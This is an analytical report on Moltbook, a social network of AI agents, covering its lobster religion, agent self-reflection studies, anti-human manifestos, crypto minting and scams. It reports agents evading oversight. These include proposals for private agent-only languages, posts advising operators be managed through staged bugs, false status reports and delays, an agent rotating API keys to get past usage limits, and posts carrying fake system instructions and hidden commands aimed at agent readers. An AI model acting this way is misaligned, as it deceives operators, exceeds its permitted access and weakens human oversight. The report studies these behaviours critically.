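The Church of Crustianity's *The Holy Scriptures of Crustianity* presents another lobster faith on the site as an experiment in letting 300,000 agents write a moral system from scratch. Its leader, the Lord High Lobster, supplies the framework and "takes all the credit". AI-Noon, the family prayer assistant, drew on Islam instead. When another agent wrote that it felt it had a sister, AI-Noon replied that Islamic jurisprudence would probably recognize the relationship. Alexander saw evidence that AI-Noon's job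 had put it in "an Islamic frame of mind", but not that it had a religion.

### Explanations of the religion

Li believes that a person composed the founding post, citing its absurd humor, specific numbers and religious language, but these are weak evidence. The number 63 was the count of free seats, which the church's status script shows to anyone who runs it, and language models write mock scripture easily. Li's other evidence is the account's irregular posting times, which are not a reliable sign of who was writing.

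Li makes a similar argument about the first post on consciousness, which discussed error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li considers it consistent with "careful human composition". It is probably the post by an agent named Dominus that Lewis lists as "Error Correction is Everywhere". That same night, Dominus published a 601-character comment less than half a second after its previous one. A person could still have written the earlier post, but software was clearly running the account. One would also expect a language model to write fluently across several fields.

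Ethan Mollick explains Moltbook in general as agents role-playing from their training data, which should lead them to produce familiar genres without being asked. Crustafarianism fits this explanation well. Its name resembles Pastafarianism, the internet's parody religion of the Flying Spaghetti Monster, and its scripture rewrites the Bible. Alexander adds that models trained heavily on Reddit should be unusually good at imitating its users, except that on Moltbook the agents are "playing themselves". When he sent his own agent to Moltbook, it wrote comments much like everybody else's. This is decent evidence that agents can muse about existence without a human writing the words for them, but founding a religion involves much more than writing a comment.

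The agents' software explains the lobster imagery. OpenClaw had a lobster theme from its first days as Clawdbot, and it was renamed Moltbot only two days before the founding post. The names of both the software and the forum the agents were reading therefore referred to claws or molting. If this explanation is right, OpenClaw agents should invent lobster religions and agents on other software should use different imagery, but nobody seems to have tested this. The software doesn't explain why the agents, or their operators, wanted a religion.

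Some models may also drift towards spiritual subjects when they talk to each other. This might help explain why Claude-based agents received Crustafarianism warmly, but probably not how it began. According to Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic has acknowledged that two copies of Claude, left to discuss anything they like, end up on "cosmic bliss". In a separate Anthropic experiment with a vending machine, an agent and its AI supervisor sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". Most Moltbook agents ran on Claude, but such drift would be expected to develop gradually over long conversations, and Moltbook had almost none. In Zhang and colleagues' data, 0.09 per cent of comments were at reply depth 2 or beyond. Crustafarianism was also complete from its first post, with a fixed number of seats and a joke in its name.

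The last three explanations are compatible. The religion could have taken its parody-church form from the agents' training, its lobsters from their software, and its subject from their forgetting. These explanations would apply equally well whether rk suggested a religion or was asleep when it was founded.

### Forgetting and changing models

Posts about consciousness were far more common than posts about Crustafarianism. Li's keywords for consciousness matched 10.2 per cent of posts and comments before the shutdown, but they include "existence" and "awareness", which also occur in posts about other things.

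Many of the most popular posts treated memory as a practical problem. When Alexander surveyed the site, the second most upvoted post was a complaint in Chinese about context compression. The agent that wrote it called it "embarrassing" to keep forgetting things and said it had registered a second Moltbook account after forgetting the first. It shared its methods for coping and asked other agents for theirs.

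Ronin, one of the agents that Lewis studies, was impatient with agents that despaired over losing their memories. It claimed to have founded a submolt for builders, where a rule barred metaphysics. Yet in a post called "Every summary is a funeral", Ronin argued that an agent compressing its history is "deciding which memories define you". It advised agents to choose what to keep before the context window filled, since the software would otherwise do so automatically. It told agents who felt they died at the end of each session that they had a file system, unlike a chatbot.

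The agent S1nth wrote about the Ship of Theseus, the ancient puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners replace every plank. An agent's operator can replace its model, memory and code, so S1nth decided that its identity lay in "the consistent execution of a function". Lewis found the puzzle in 858 posts and comments, or only about one in 2,500. Another agent, Pith, whose model had been replaced, described the new one, Kimi, as "sharper, faster, [and] more literal". Alexander asked whether Pith had read this somewhere, noticed it in its own output, or felt it from the inside.

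### Lewis's four criteria

Lewis sets aside the last of these possibilities and asks what such an agent can do with information about itself. She calls the ability "autoreflection" and requires a system to meet four criteria:

1. Situated awareness: it identifies itself as operating in an environment that acts on it.
2. Architectural congruence: it can describe parts of its own design, rules or limits.
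3. Analysis from architecture: it uses those descriptions as evidence about its own state.
4. Incorporation and expansion: it acts on its conclusions and takes the responses back into itself.

An ordinary thermometer that reports 45°C fails the test because it only transmits a reading. Lewis imagines one that would pass. It works out that sunlight can't explain such heat at midnight in winter, checks the smoke detector, revises its explanation and activates a fireproof layer around its casing. A character bot she made on the Butterflies app in 2024 also failed. It threatened to destroy cities with malicious code, and when she pointed out that it couldn't write even the simplest Python program, the correction made no difference.

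Lewis's most detailed case is eudaemon_0, the prolific agent that wrote about security. For the first criterion, she points to its warnings about dangers on Moltbook. On 30 January it listed three incidents: an agent had discovered that it could read its operator's passwords, another had accidentally deleted its own memory, and a third had hidden a destructive command in a self-help post. Some days later, an account named SHAKEAI announced that eudaemon_0 had merged with its protocol. Within six minutes, eudaemon_0 denied this and told readers to check who had written the post.

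It also described its design correctly, writing that each agent has a SOUL.md file holding its values and voice, and that these files sit "in the open". Lewis argues that the agents must have got such details from their files and the feed rather than from training, because developers had finished training the models before Moltbook existed, and most of those models had no trace of OpenClaw either. For the third criterion, eudaemon_0 used the same facts to draw a conclusion about itself. Its identity file and mission had lasted four days, but each session was a new process "wearing a dead process's memories like a hand-me-down jacket".

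The fourth criterion depends on an idea that eudaemon_0 took from AI-Noon. Islamic scholars judge a hadith, a report of the Prophet's words or deeds, by its isnād, the chain of people who passed it on. They examine each narrator's character and memory, and one weak link casts doubt on the report. AI-Noon described this on 29 January as an early form of error correction. Within hours, eudaemon_0 was using AI-Noon's religious vocabulary, and it came to use the isnād as a model for vetting skills. Before installing a skill, an agent would check who wrote it, who had audited it and whether those people were trustworthy.

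The comparison also exposed a weakness in the scheme. If every narrator is the same scholar using the same methods, eudaemon_0 wrote, adding another link to the chain provides no further corroboration. For example, if each auditor misses a hidden theft command one time in ten, three independent auditors will all miss it only one time in a thousand. But three agents running the same model may share a blind spot, and could then all miss it nearly one time in ten. This was a serious objection to having agents check each other's skills, because most agents on the site ran on Claude.

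Other agents took up the idea. On 5 February an agent named Kindred_Stardust applied it to memory, asking how an agent could know that its loyalty was not "a malicious injection". It proposed the agent's relationship with its operator as the final witness. Lewis counts 4,618 posts and comments by other agents that use the word isnād. Although isnād is a method for tracking sources, 69 per cent of these name neither AI-Noon nor eudaemon_0, while 1,431 name eudaemon_0 and 34 name AI-Noon.

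Lewis has good evidence for the first three criteria but weaker evidence for the fourth. She concludes that eudaemon_0 "modified its own memory files" to include AI-Noon's ideas because it kept using them across sessions, but she hasn't seen the files. An agent that reads Moltbook at each visit could pick the ideas up again from its own old posts or anyone else's posts, without adding anything to MEMORY.md. Lewis allows that the public record may have served as its storage, but then almost any agent that rereads its own threads would come close to passing. The Church of Molt's script is better evidence of a lasting change to an agent's files, although it required no reasoning from the agent. Lewis's examples also show agents proposing and discussing chains of trust for skills, but they don't include an agent refusing a skill because its chain was broken.

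### Function and experience

The case studies support the claim that at least some agents could describe their own situation accurately and draw sensible conclusions from it, and that their ideas influenced what other agents wrote. Ronin complained that limits on its use of a model were stopping it from working, then reported building a system that switched to another API key whenever it reached a limit. An agent that can reason this way about its own limits may get around restrictions that its operator meant to keep, whether or not it feels anything.

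Lewis deliberately leaves out consciousness, and her criteria could not establish it. Her imaginary thermometer meets all four, and few people would conclude that it has experiences. An agent also does not need to look inward to learn that its memory resets, because it can read about this in its configuration files. Lewis's argument that these details came from files rather than training supports this point.

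Reports of feelings are different, because no file can confirm them. An agent named DuckBot wrote that a day on Moltbook had exhausted it. Dominus replied that it felt the same, but could not tell whether this was real experience or "sophisticated pattern-matching". A model trained on people's accounts of tiredness would probably write such a post whether or not it felt tired, so the post is poor evidence either way. Denials are also poor evidence, because developers can train a model to make them. Lewis notes that researchers also use behavior to look for self-awareness in dolphins and magpies, for example by testing whether they recognize themselves in a mirror. Unlike language models, however, these animals have not learned from human descriptions of self-awareness.

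Asking an agent whether its posts are sincere doesn't help much. When Alexander asked his own agent, it answered that they were "some mixture" and that it could not be certain what lay underneath. As he pointed out in Astral Codex Ten, the answer raises the same problem, since nobody knows how to interpret it either.

### Identity talk and interaction

Zhang and colleagues tested whether agents that wrote a lot about identity were more sociable. They ranked agents with at least three posts by how densely the agents used terms such as "consciousness" and "autonomy", and divided them into quarters. They then counted how many different agents each one had interacted with.

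| Use of identity language | Mean number of partners | Mean number of posts |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 18.0 | 11.7 |
| Second quarter | 31.1 | 12.3 |
| Third quarter | 35.4 | 11.9 |
| Highest quarter | 22.1 | 10.1 |

When agents were grouped into quarters by their use of identity language, the number of partners rose through the first three quarters, but the heaviest users had 38 per cent fewer partners than the third quarter. The paper calls this the "performative identity paradox". Its abstract states that the agents who discuss consciousness most "interact least", but in its own figures the agents that used the least identity language had the fewest partners.

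Part of that fall may reflect lower activity, because the top quarter posted less. Measured per post, the gap shrinks from 38 to about 26 per cent. The averages could also be misleading, because a few Moltbook accounts made tens of thousands of comments each, and a handful of them in the third quarter would raise its mean considerably. Zhang and colleagues caution that the finding is only a correlation and may partly reflect how particular agent software works. For instance, an agent whose SOUL.md told it to contemplate its nature might post monologues and seldom reply to anyone.

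A few prolific accounts can also make identity talk look more widespread than it is. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (Cha and Kim, 2026) examined posts from April and May for claims about AI agents as a group. A strong claim had to speak for agents collectively and do at least two further things, such as describing a shared situation, contrasting agents with humans or companies, or asserting what agents are owed. Only 26 of the 227 authors in the main analysis made any strong claims, and two of them made 44 per cent of the total. The counts are uncertain because a second AI model, checking a sample, agreed with only 38 per cent of the first model's strong-claim labels. Cha and Kim compare the busiest authors to the organizers who give a human movement its message, but they acknowledge that a few high-volume accounts with particular prompts or training would produce the same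 data.

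## Manifestos against humans and proposals for private languages

The posts that caused the most alarm in Moltbook's first week called for the destruction of humanity or suggested that agents communicate in ways people could not follow. Such posts were rare, and some of the best-known examples were advertisements or fakes. The genuine ones raised the harder question of whether a threat matters if the agent making it is only playing a role.

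### "THE AI MANIFESTO: TOTAL PURGE"

By 31 January, one of the most popular posts on the site was a manifesto by an account named "evil". Its four articles were titled "The Human Plague", "Shatter The Cage", "The Final Deletion" and "The World of Steel". The account wrote that "Humans are a failure" and "Humans are made of rot and greed", according to the Express Tribune's *Moltbook* (2026). The technology site nextpit described the manifesto as a four-step plan for "total human extinction", which the agent justified by people's greed, weakness and damage to the environment. Futurism reported that the investor Bryan Johnson shared a screenshot and called it "terrifying".

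The manifesto's popularity with agents is hard to establish. The Express Tribune reported that it had tens of thousands of upvotes but little discussion underneath. Norway's Simula Research Laboratory analyzed 19,802 posts from the first 72 hours, and its *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026) mentions anti-human manifestos with hundreds of thousands of upvotes. But in the archive that Zhang and colleagues used, which runs to 5 February, the post by "evil" has 190 points and 2,966 comments. Downvotes may have cancelled most of the upvotes, or Moltbook may have removed upvotes because operators could inflate scores at the time.

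Agents' replies were divided, and nextpit found most of them dismissive or incoherent. One agent wrote that the manifesto was "giving edgy teenage energy" and pointed out that humans had created agents. Zhang and colleagues say that 17 per cent of responses treated it as a legitimate philosophical position, which they consider a failure to recognize hostile content. They give the same percentage for responses to all the posts they class as attacks, so it may not have been measured separately for the manifesto. The category could also include replies that took the manifesto's premises seriously but rejected them.

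It is unclear who ran "evil" or what instructions it had. The name suggests that somebody set the account up as a villain. Moltbook had other stock characters, such as a pirate named Captain Clawd, and Scott Alexander assumed in his second survey of the site, *Moltbook: After The First Weekend*, that their operators had told them to play the part. When he searched X for operators' prompts, he found only four disclosures, one of them from an agent, and most amounted to "go viral" or "be crazy". One operator had asked for something provocative, and a manifesto against humans is an obvious way to meet that request. Another operator was more specific. According to the Daily Dot, the X user @KookCapitalLLC published screenshots showing how they had directed their bot to post a plan to "overthrow humanity".

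An agent might also write a manifesto without any such prompt. Tech Brew (2026) argued that any version of Moltbook would probably have included one, because people have written so many stories about robots taking over the world. Platformer describes a precedent in Act I, a 2024 project in which the pseudonymous researcher janus let chatbots talk to people and to each other. The bots once attempted a revolution, then backed out and tried to cover up the evidence. It is therefore hard to tell from the manifesto's text whether a person asked for it.

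### How common hostility was

Zhang and colleagues searched posts from Moltbook's first nine days for anti-human and pro-human keywords. They found 646 anti-human posts (0.47 per cent of the total) and 13,644 pro-human posts (9.92 per cent), about 21 times as many. Roughly nine posts in ten matched neither set of keywords.

A keyword search can't separate a threat from a joke, and Zhang and colleagues note that the anti-human content was often satirical. A post condemning the manifesto might use many of the same words. A search can also miss hostility, for example when an agent argues in dry technical language that human supervisors are a security flaw. The pro-human count is also imprecise, because Moltbook's own instructions encouraged agents to write about helping "your human", and a friendly post may only show that an agent followed them. Still, unless these errors were enormous, anti-human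 posts were a small minority.

Li used a different list of keywords and found a similar share before the February shutdown, 0.43 per cent of posts. After the restart, the share was 0.06 per cent. This 7.22-fold fall was the largest among the study's six themes, and Li takes it as the strongest sign that people had been prompting agents to post on a theme. On this reading, operators had been asking their agents for manifestos and did not start again after they had to reconnect the agents.

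Anti-human posts must have fallen in number as well as in share, from something like 500 before Moltbook went offline to about 60 afterwards. The site had a little over 124,000 posts around the time it went offline, and Li's data reach 226,938 by 10 February, so the two periods had roughly similar numbers of posts.

But as with Crustafarianism, the subject may have lost its novelty, both for operators hoping to go viral and for their agents. Many early agents also stopped posting, whether or not people were prompting them. Of 629 agents that Li classed as autonomous in the first part of the study, 474 posted nothing in the rest of it.

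Li's other evidence on this theme is weak. The earliest anti-human post, at 01:01 UTC on 30 January, came from an account that Li does not name, whose coefficient of variation of 0.881 is in Li's mixed range and so doesn't show whether a person was involved. Li also points out that 97.1 per cent of anti-human content was in top-level posts rather than replies, as though somebody had injected it. But the average for all six themes was 91 per cent, and people or agents would naturally publish a manifesto as a separate post.

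### Private languages

In one widely shared post, an agent complained that "the humans are screenshotting us". Platformer reported that the post led other agents to propose an "agent-only language for private communication". The original post was mostly reassuring, and Engadget's *What the hell is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents?* quotes its lines "We're not scary" and "We're just building". On 1 February, Moltbook's X account joked that agents might start "communicating where you can't see".

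Beltoft, Brach and colleagues analyzed more than 500 Moltbook posts that proposed new languages. Their paper, *Emergent Languages in Populations of Language Model Agents*, appeared in the proceedings of the AAAI/ACM conference on AI, ethics and society in October 2026. The two main purposes of the proposals were to save tokens, the units of text by which model providers charge, and to evade human oversight. A language designed only to save money could still make oversight harder if people can't read it. Even if all 500 posts had appeared in Moltbook's first nine days, they would have made up only about 0.4 per cent of the posts from that period.

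Talk of secret languages declined less than the manifestos did. Li's keywords for it matched 0.75 per cent of content before the shutdown and 0.48 per cent afterwards, the smallest fall of the six themes. Li suggests that the subject persisted partly because agents tend to discuss what AI can do. The keywords presumably also matched posts that reported on the idea or mocked it.

*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026), a paper on how safety may erode in groups of agents, describes one proposal for a new language that attracted interest. An agent named SendItHighor objected that English was verbose and ambiguous and used too many tokens, and offered a compact notation instead. Agents including Strykes and Rumi_FoxMiko adopted it in their replies, suggested improvements and extended it to controlling internet-connected devices.

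The paper treats this as a spontaneous move towards encryption, but SendItHighor explained the notation on a site that anyone can read. The replies are also limited evidence of adoption, because an agent can easily imitate the style of the post it is answering. To count as a working language, the notation would have to stay in use in other threads or in the agents' work, and replies to the original proposal cannot show that it did.

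*In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) compares the episode to a scare in 2017, when researchers at Facebook and Georgia Tech trained chatbots to bargain with each other over books, hats and balls. Because the training gave the bots no incentive to stick to English, they drifted into a repetitive shorthand that looked like gibberish but conveyed how many items each wanted. The researchers adjusted the experiment because they wanted bots that could bargain with people, but newspapers reported that Facebook had shut the bots down in alarm.

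Facebook's bots changed their language because this helped them achieve their training goal. The models behind Moltbook's agents had finished training, so activity on the site could not reinforce a useful code in the same way. Kahn thinks the agents asked for private channels because a language model would predict such requests on a forum of bots. Their training data included science fiction, many Reddit posts in which users asked to continue in private messages, and probably the press coverage of the 2017 experiment.

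This is a good explanation of why agents made the proposals, but it doesn't rule out a lasting private language. An OpenClaw agent can save a set of conventions in its memory file and load them the next day without any change to its model. Kahn also expects the risk to grow if developers build agents that keep learning from their interactions. In other work from 2017, Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel of OpenAI found that agents trained to coordinate on tasks developed their own language, with parts they could combine into new messages.

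### Checks on the screenshots

Most people saw Moltbook through screenshots on X, which were even less reliable than the site. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute looked for the sources of several viral screenshots and wrote that "a lot of the Moltbook stuff is fake". Kahn, without naming Stewart, describes what appears to be the same investigation, which covered the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. Two led to accounts whose human owners were marketing AI messaging apps, and the third showed a post that did not exist.

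Platformer lists other fakes, including a post in which an agent seemed to publish its operator's credit card details. Another supposedly showed a test that agents had devised to keep humans out, which required 10,000 clicks in less than a second. Tech Brew mentions a viral post in which an agent described a conversation with its operator that never took place, though the agent could have made this up without human help.

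A marketing link doesn't prove that a person wrote the post. eudaemon_0, for instance, promoted its operator's messaging app but commented faster than a person could type. The link does suggest a more ordinary motive than conspiracy. Stewart's checks covered only a few famous images, chosen because they had spread, so they can't be used to estimate how much of Moltbook was fake. The about 500 language proposals in the later study were posts on the site.

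### Propaganda, group identity and stereotypes

Three larger studies covered more than the viral posts. Jose, Nair and Greenstadt (2026), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook*, used a language model to identify propaganda among 673,127 posts that agents had published by early March. They defined propaganda as the use of rhetorical techniques in a deliberate attempt to push readers towards an agenda. Two experts checked a sample of 800 posts, and the model's labels matched theirs about as well as the two experts' labels matched each other.

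Political propaganda made up 1 per cent of all posts but 42 per cent of political ones. Only 1,402 of 93,714 agents had posted any, and 50 of them wrote 49 per cent of it. The communities with the highest concentrations seem, from their names, to mix human and agent politics. Political propaganda made up 82 per cent of posts in 26elections and 76 per cent in themoltariat.

Other agents mostly did not reply with propaganda of their own. Under political propaganda posts, 69 per cent of comments were neither political nor propaganda, and 6.6 per cent were political propaganda. Under ordinary posts, 2.1 per cent of comments were political propaganda, but some difference would be expected when agents reply to a political subject. Jose and colleagues did not test whether reading propaganda changed what an agent posted later.

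Cha and Kim found a similar concentration in claims about AI agents as a group, where two authors made 44 per cent of the strong claims. To test whether outside events prompted such claims, they coded 1,706 posts from 15 days in April and May. Strong claims appeared in 11.9 per cent of posts about legal and government decisions and 3 per cent of posts about no particular event. But a single author had written 46 per cent of the strong claims about legal events, and the difference was no longer statistically significant in an analysis better suited to such sparse data. Strong claims didn't attract extra comments.

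Xu, Wu and Chang (2026), in *How Agents Represent Humans*, studied generalizations about people. From nearly 1.1 million posts they extracted 17,343 sentences with forms such as "humans are" or "why do humans always", and used GPT-5.1 to classify which ones expressed a stereotype. Of the 5,248 containing judgments about humans' competence, autonomy, friendliness or morality, 68.5 per cent concerned competence. The usual complaint was that people are slow, forgetful or unable to understand what agents do.

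Xu and colleagues say that 40 to 46 per cent of judgments were negative throughout the period. Their breakdown gives 73 per cent for the four categories, so the lower figures probably also include another 5,695 sentences, most of which described humans without judging them. Even if each of the 5,248 judgments had come from a different post, fewer than one post in 200 would have contained one.

The study also found a small number of posts that were hostile in more practical ways than the manifesto by "evil". Some described human supervision as a leash and a security vulnerability. Others recommended managing operators through staged bugs, false status reports or deliberate delays. A few replies endorsed such ideas. Of the 36 posts that called people "meatbags" or something similar and received comments, 11 had a comment that repeated the language. In five cases the commenter had not used such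 a term before, but without a comparison group it's impossible to say whether the post caused this.

### The argument over what it meant

Elon Musk's remark about "the very early stages of the singularity" referred to a predicted point at which AI surpasses human intelligence. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, called Moltbook "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently. A takeoff is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability. According to Platformer, the screenshots he was quoting were fake. Karpathy later called much of the site a "dumpster fire" and warned people against running the software on their own computers. But he didn't withdraw his main point, quoted in Engadget, that nobody had previously connected so many capable agents, each with its own data and tools, through a shared space.

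Others thought there was little to explain. Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026) quotes MIT Technology Review's verdict that even the posts written by bots were "more puppetry than autonomy". In the same article Cobus Greyling of Kore.ai, which builds agent systems for businesses, said that "nothing happens without explicit human direction". His claim is true of setting up an agent but too strong for what follows, because the heartbeat lets an agent visit the site and choose a subject without a new request.

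Simon Willison's criticism applies whether or not humans controlled the agents. He told the New York Times that the agents were acting out science fiction they had absorbed in training. He dismissed the results as "complete slop" but also saw them as evidence that agents had become significantly more powerful over the previous few months. These opinions are compatible, since an agent can write a derivative manifesto and still be good at using a computer. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers behind the 2017 Facebook experiment, told Kahn that such reactions reveal more about people, who want to find intentions in machines, than about the bots.

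Kahn accepts that the agents were engaging in mimicry, but points out that they could run commands on their operators' computers and act across the internet. The difference between imitating a plot and carrying one out "may become somewhat moot" if the agent takes the same steps in both cases. An agent playing a villain cannot exterminate humanity, but it could delete its operator's files or send a false status report, and the damage would be the same whether or not it intended harm.

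Alexander makes this argument more precise by asking whether a post has real causes and real effects. For example, if an agent complains about a crypto project, he asks whether it is really working on one and whether it will avoid such projects when it next has a choice. He gives the analogy of a man who plays a barbarian warlord at a fair so faithfully that he recruits a horde and takes over the city, at which point it no longer matters that he was acting.

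Alexander judged Moltbook "not too real yet" by this test. Agents founded movements easily but seldom continued them. One agent proposed a 24-hour strike against model providers on 1 March, during which agents would switch to open-source models, and two others offered to join. Alexander said that even a small strike would change his mind, but he doubted that agents could organize one a month ahead. The best Claude model then available succeeded about half the time at programming tasks that take a person four hours. He expected that limit to double every five months, reaching about 16 hours by December 2026.

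Alexander was unsure what would happen as agents became more capable. He suspected that "fake evil plotting" would become real once the plots were good enough. But developers train models to refuse real plots, so the agents might drop the role when the harm became practical. Alternatively, a setting as strange as a forum for lobster-themed bots might weaken training that works well in an ordinary chat. The manifesto by "evil" doesn't show which would happen, because it contained no plan that the agents reading it could carry out.

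## Crypto tokens, scams and manufactured popularity

Many posts on Moltbook were meant to make money or collect votes. At first the site did little to stop one person from posting or voting thousands of times, so some of the best-known statistics about Moltbook reflect the activity of scripts run by a handful of people.

### The MOLT token

MOLT is a memecoin, a crypto token that gives its holders no share in a business and whose price depends on attention. It trades on Base, a blockchain that the crypto exchange Coinbase runs. At the end of January it rose over 1,800 per cent in 24 hours, rising faster after the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen followed Moltbook's account on X. cryptonewz's *A Reddit-like social network for AI agents is getting weird* (2026), a copy of a CoinDesk article, gives the gain as more than 7,000 per cent. Both figures could be right, because the gain depends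 on the starting price. Prices in CoinMarketCap's *Moltbook price* show a gain of about 340,000 per cent from MOLT's low on 28 January, the day Moltbook opened, to its peak two days later.

It is unclear who issued the token. Moltbook wrote that it "didn't make" the token, according to Bashir's *Meta Acquires AI Agent Platform Moltbook* (2026). Neither The Defiant, in *Base AI Agent Ecosystem Surges as AI Social Platform Moltbook Goes Viral*, nor DL News, in *What is Moltbook?*, could confirm a link between the token and Moltbook. According to cryptonewz, the issuer used a service named BankrBot, and Moltbook's X account appeared to claim the trading fees.

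The fee claim and the denial can both be true, because an issuer can assign a token's trading fees to somebody else. The Defiant describes a case in which somebody created a token named CLAWD and directed all its trading fees to an agent belonging to Austin Griffith of the Ethereum Foundation. Griffith said that neither he nor the agent had issued it. Moltbook could likewise have profited from MOLT without having started it.

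Estimates of MOLT's peak market value run from $93 million to over $120 million. By 3 February it had fallen to $25.7 million, and by late February to less than $2 million. Bashir reported that MOLT jumped 258 per cent when Meta bought Moltbook in March, although the purchase gave the token's holders nothing. In late November CoinMarketCap put the market value at about $209,000, held among about 29,000 holders and down more than 99 per cent from the peak.

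Agents also issued tokens through a launchpad called Clawnch, which let bots on Moltbook and other platforms create tokens and collect a fee on each trade. By 3 February it had launched over 8,600 tokens, and The Defiant put the agents' earnings at more than $1.3 million, or about $150 per token. A few tokens probably earned a lot, while thousands earned almost nothing. Base's developer documentation now gives a total of about 140,000 tokens from Clawnch and the sources it tracks, including Moltbook.

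### Minting by posting

An agent could also claim tokens by posting a fixed text that names a protocol (mbc-20), an operation (mint) and a token, such as CLAW. The format resembles one that people use to create tokens on Bitcoin, where the text moves no money and a separate program reads the messages and tallies who owns what. If every post is a new claim, posting the same text more often and from more accounts yields more tokens, whether or not anyone reads the posts.

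These posts took up a large part of the site. Hua, Lin and Hsieh (2026), in *Do AI Agents Gossip?*, started with 2,126,738 posts from Moltbook's first seven weeks. To focus on conversation among agents, they dropped five minting channels and every submolt with fewer than one comment per 20 posts, which removed 449,161 posts, or 21 per cent.

Removing those posts still left much of the minting text behind. Hua and colleagues drew 1,500 posts at random from the remainder and found minting text in 860 of them (57.3 per cent), because agents also posted it in ordinary submolts such as general. In 212 of the 860, it came at the end of a longer template post. If the same share holds across the whole remainder, about 960,000 of those posts contained minting text. On that estimate, it appeared in at least 45 per cent of all posts from those seven weeks, and in as much as 66 per cent if all the removed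 posts contained it too.

Earlier data show the same activity on a smaller scale. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) sorted 232,000 posts from the first 12 days into more than 60 topics, and minting came first. Zhang and colleagues found the same CLAW minting text posted 2,411 times under 136 account names, with an average score of 1.3, and call this the largest coordinated operation in their data. But identical text is weak evidence of coordination, since everyone who wants to mint CLAW has to post the same words. The 136 accounts could have belonged to one person or to dozens who had heard about the same token.

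Keyword searches can badly overstate how much agents discussed crypto. Zhang and colleagues found a crypto keyword in 55.5 per cent of posts, but many of the matches were for "MOLT", which is also part of the site's name. Only 35 posts explicitly discussed the MOLT token.

Minting also shows a weakness in Li's timing method. The method rated a group of 156 posts about minting CLAW as 64 per cent autonomous, even though posting a fixed text involves no choices.

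### Scams

In *When Agents Talk*, the security firm 10a Labs (2026) used a language model to sort 228,684 posts from the first 17 days by the harm they might do. The model labelled 18.28 per cent of them harmful. Most of these fell into a broad category of manipulative rhetoric, including flattery and appeals to fear, which the firm warns may catch too many posts. The narrower malicious category, which covers scams, credential theft and attempts to make agents run harmful commands, contains 3,378 posts, or 1.48 per cent of the total. A security expert checked posts in this category by hand.

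Two accounts wrote the largest group of malicious posts, a scam selling automated trading signals, which had about 207 posts, or 6.13 per cent of the category. Another two accounts wrote about 181 posts predicting the collapse of civilization. The third group, links to crypto scams, had about 112 posts from 112 accounts, or roughly one per account. These links could have come from 112 separate scammers or from one scammer who used a new account for each link.

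A scam aimed at agents could work without deceiving a person, because some agents control crypto wallets and can make payments without approval from a bank or their operator. It is unknown whether this happened on Moltbook. 10a Labs measured what agents were exposed to but did not check whether any of them acted on it or lost money.

The better-documented harm happened off the site, to people who traded tokens or installed software. When OpenClaw changed its name from Clawdbot in late January, mistakes in moving its accounts let outsiders take over some of its old X and GitHub handles and promote tokens as if the project had issued them. A fake ClawdBot token reached a market value of $16 million before falling by 90 per cent, according to cryptonewz's *Fake 'ClawdBot' AI Token Hits $16M Before 90% Crash*. Some early buyers reported gains, presumably at the expense of later buyers.

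Scammers also used OpenClaw's skill registry, ClawHub. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenSourceMalware, which tracks malicious software, had found 14 skills there that posed as crypto trading tools and infected the computers of people who installed them. Neither report gives the victims' total losses.

### The floods of 31 January

On 31 January, two accounts, Hackerclaw and thehackerman, published 7,179 posts between them. 10a Labs divides these into two campaigns. The first repeated a slogan that began "Karma for Karma" and ended "No more humans". It started with one post at 04:24 UTC, probably a test, followed by 199 posts in one minute at 15:49. At 16:06, Hackerclaw published 4,999 posts in one minute, or about 83 a second. Another 96 followed that evening.

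The second campaign began at 16:33 and ran in bursts until just after 20:00, with 1,018 of its 1,884 posts made in a single minute. The campaign's posts contained fake system instructions for agents to upvote them and follow the accounts. If Li's figure of nearly 43,000 posts a day is right for that date, the two accounts wrote about a sixth of the site's posts that day.

The site evidently didn't enforce the skill file's limit of ten posts an hour, and the lobster puzzles came later.

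10a Labs thinks a single operator probably controlled both accounts. The accounts had similar names, posted the same texts and were active on the same day. This is uncertain mainly because Moltbook's database was still open, so an outsider could have taken the keys to either account. Even then, one person could have been behind all the posts.

The "No more humans" campaign also shows how a single script can distort a survey of what agents think. It had 5,295 posts, about eight times as many as all the anti-human posts that Zhang and colleagues counted. Their archive seems to have missed most of it, since the largest set of identical posts they report is the 2,411 minting texts. If the archive had captured the campaign and the keywords had matched its slogan, anti-human posts would have looked far more common, even though no additional agents had turned against humanity.

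### Four accounts with 131,399 comments

The comments were just as lopsided. In Li's data, four accounts wrote 32.4 per cent of the comments: EnronEnjoyer (46,074), WinWard (40,219), MilkMan (30,970) and SlimeZone (14,136). Of those comments with a usable timestamp, 99.8 per cent date from 5 February.

The 32 per cent is the four accounts' share of the comments Li collected, which were only a fraction of the 3.86 million on the site. If the accounts wrote no other comments, their share of the total was about 3.4 per cent. The true share is probably between these two figures. Zhang and colleagues, using a different archive, found that the same four accounts wrote 28 per cent of its comments.

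Li argues that one person controlled all four accounts. They were active on the same day and stopped at about the same time. On the 877 posts where at least two of them commented, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, and three-quarters of the gaps were under a minute. They also chose similar posts, at least 97 per cent of which had fewer than ten upvotes, compared with about 60 per cent for other commenters. Li suggests that a script worked through new posts and left a comment from each account in turn, so that the comments would appear near the top.

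Short gaps alone are weaker evidence than Li suggests. Comments arrived quickly across the whole site, and Zhang and colleagues found a median of 16 seconds between a post and its first comment. Unrelated scripts watching the same feed of new posts would often comment within seconds of each other. But the four accounts took about 12 minutes on average to reach a post, and chance is less likely to explain why they still commented within seconds of each other.

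Li also reports evidence against a single controller. The four accounts' comments were more varied than other commenters', with an average similarity of 0.157 within each account compared with a baseline of 0.258 (1 would mean identical). Li takes this to mean that there were either several operators or one who deliberately varied the text. However, comments from different accounts in the group were about as similar (0.160) as comments from the same account. If four people had each written their own prompt, comments from the same account would probably be more alike than comments from different accounts. This slightly favours a common source of text. Overall, a single controller is likely, but the data do not identify that person.

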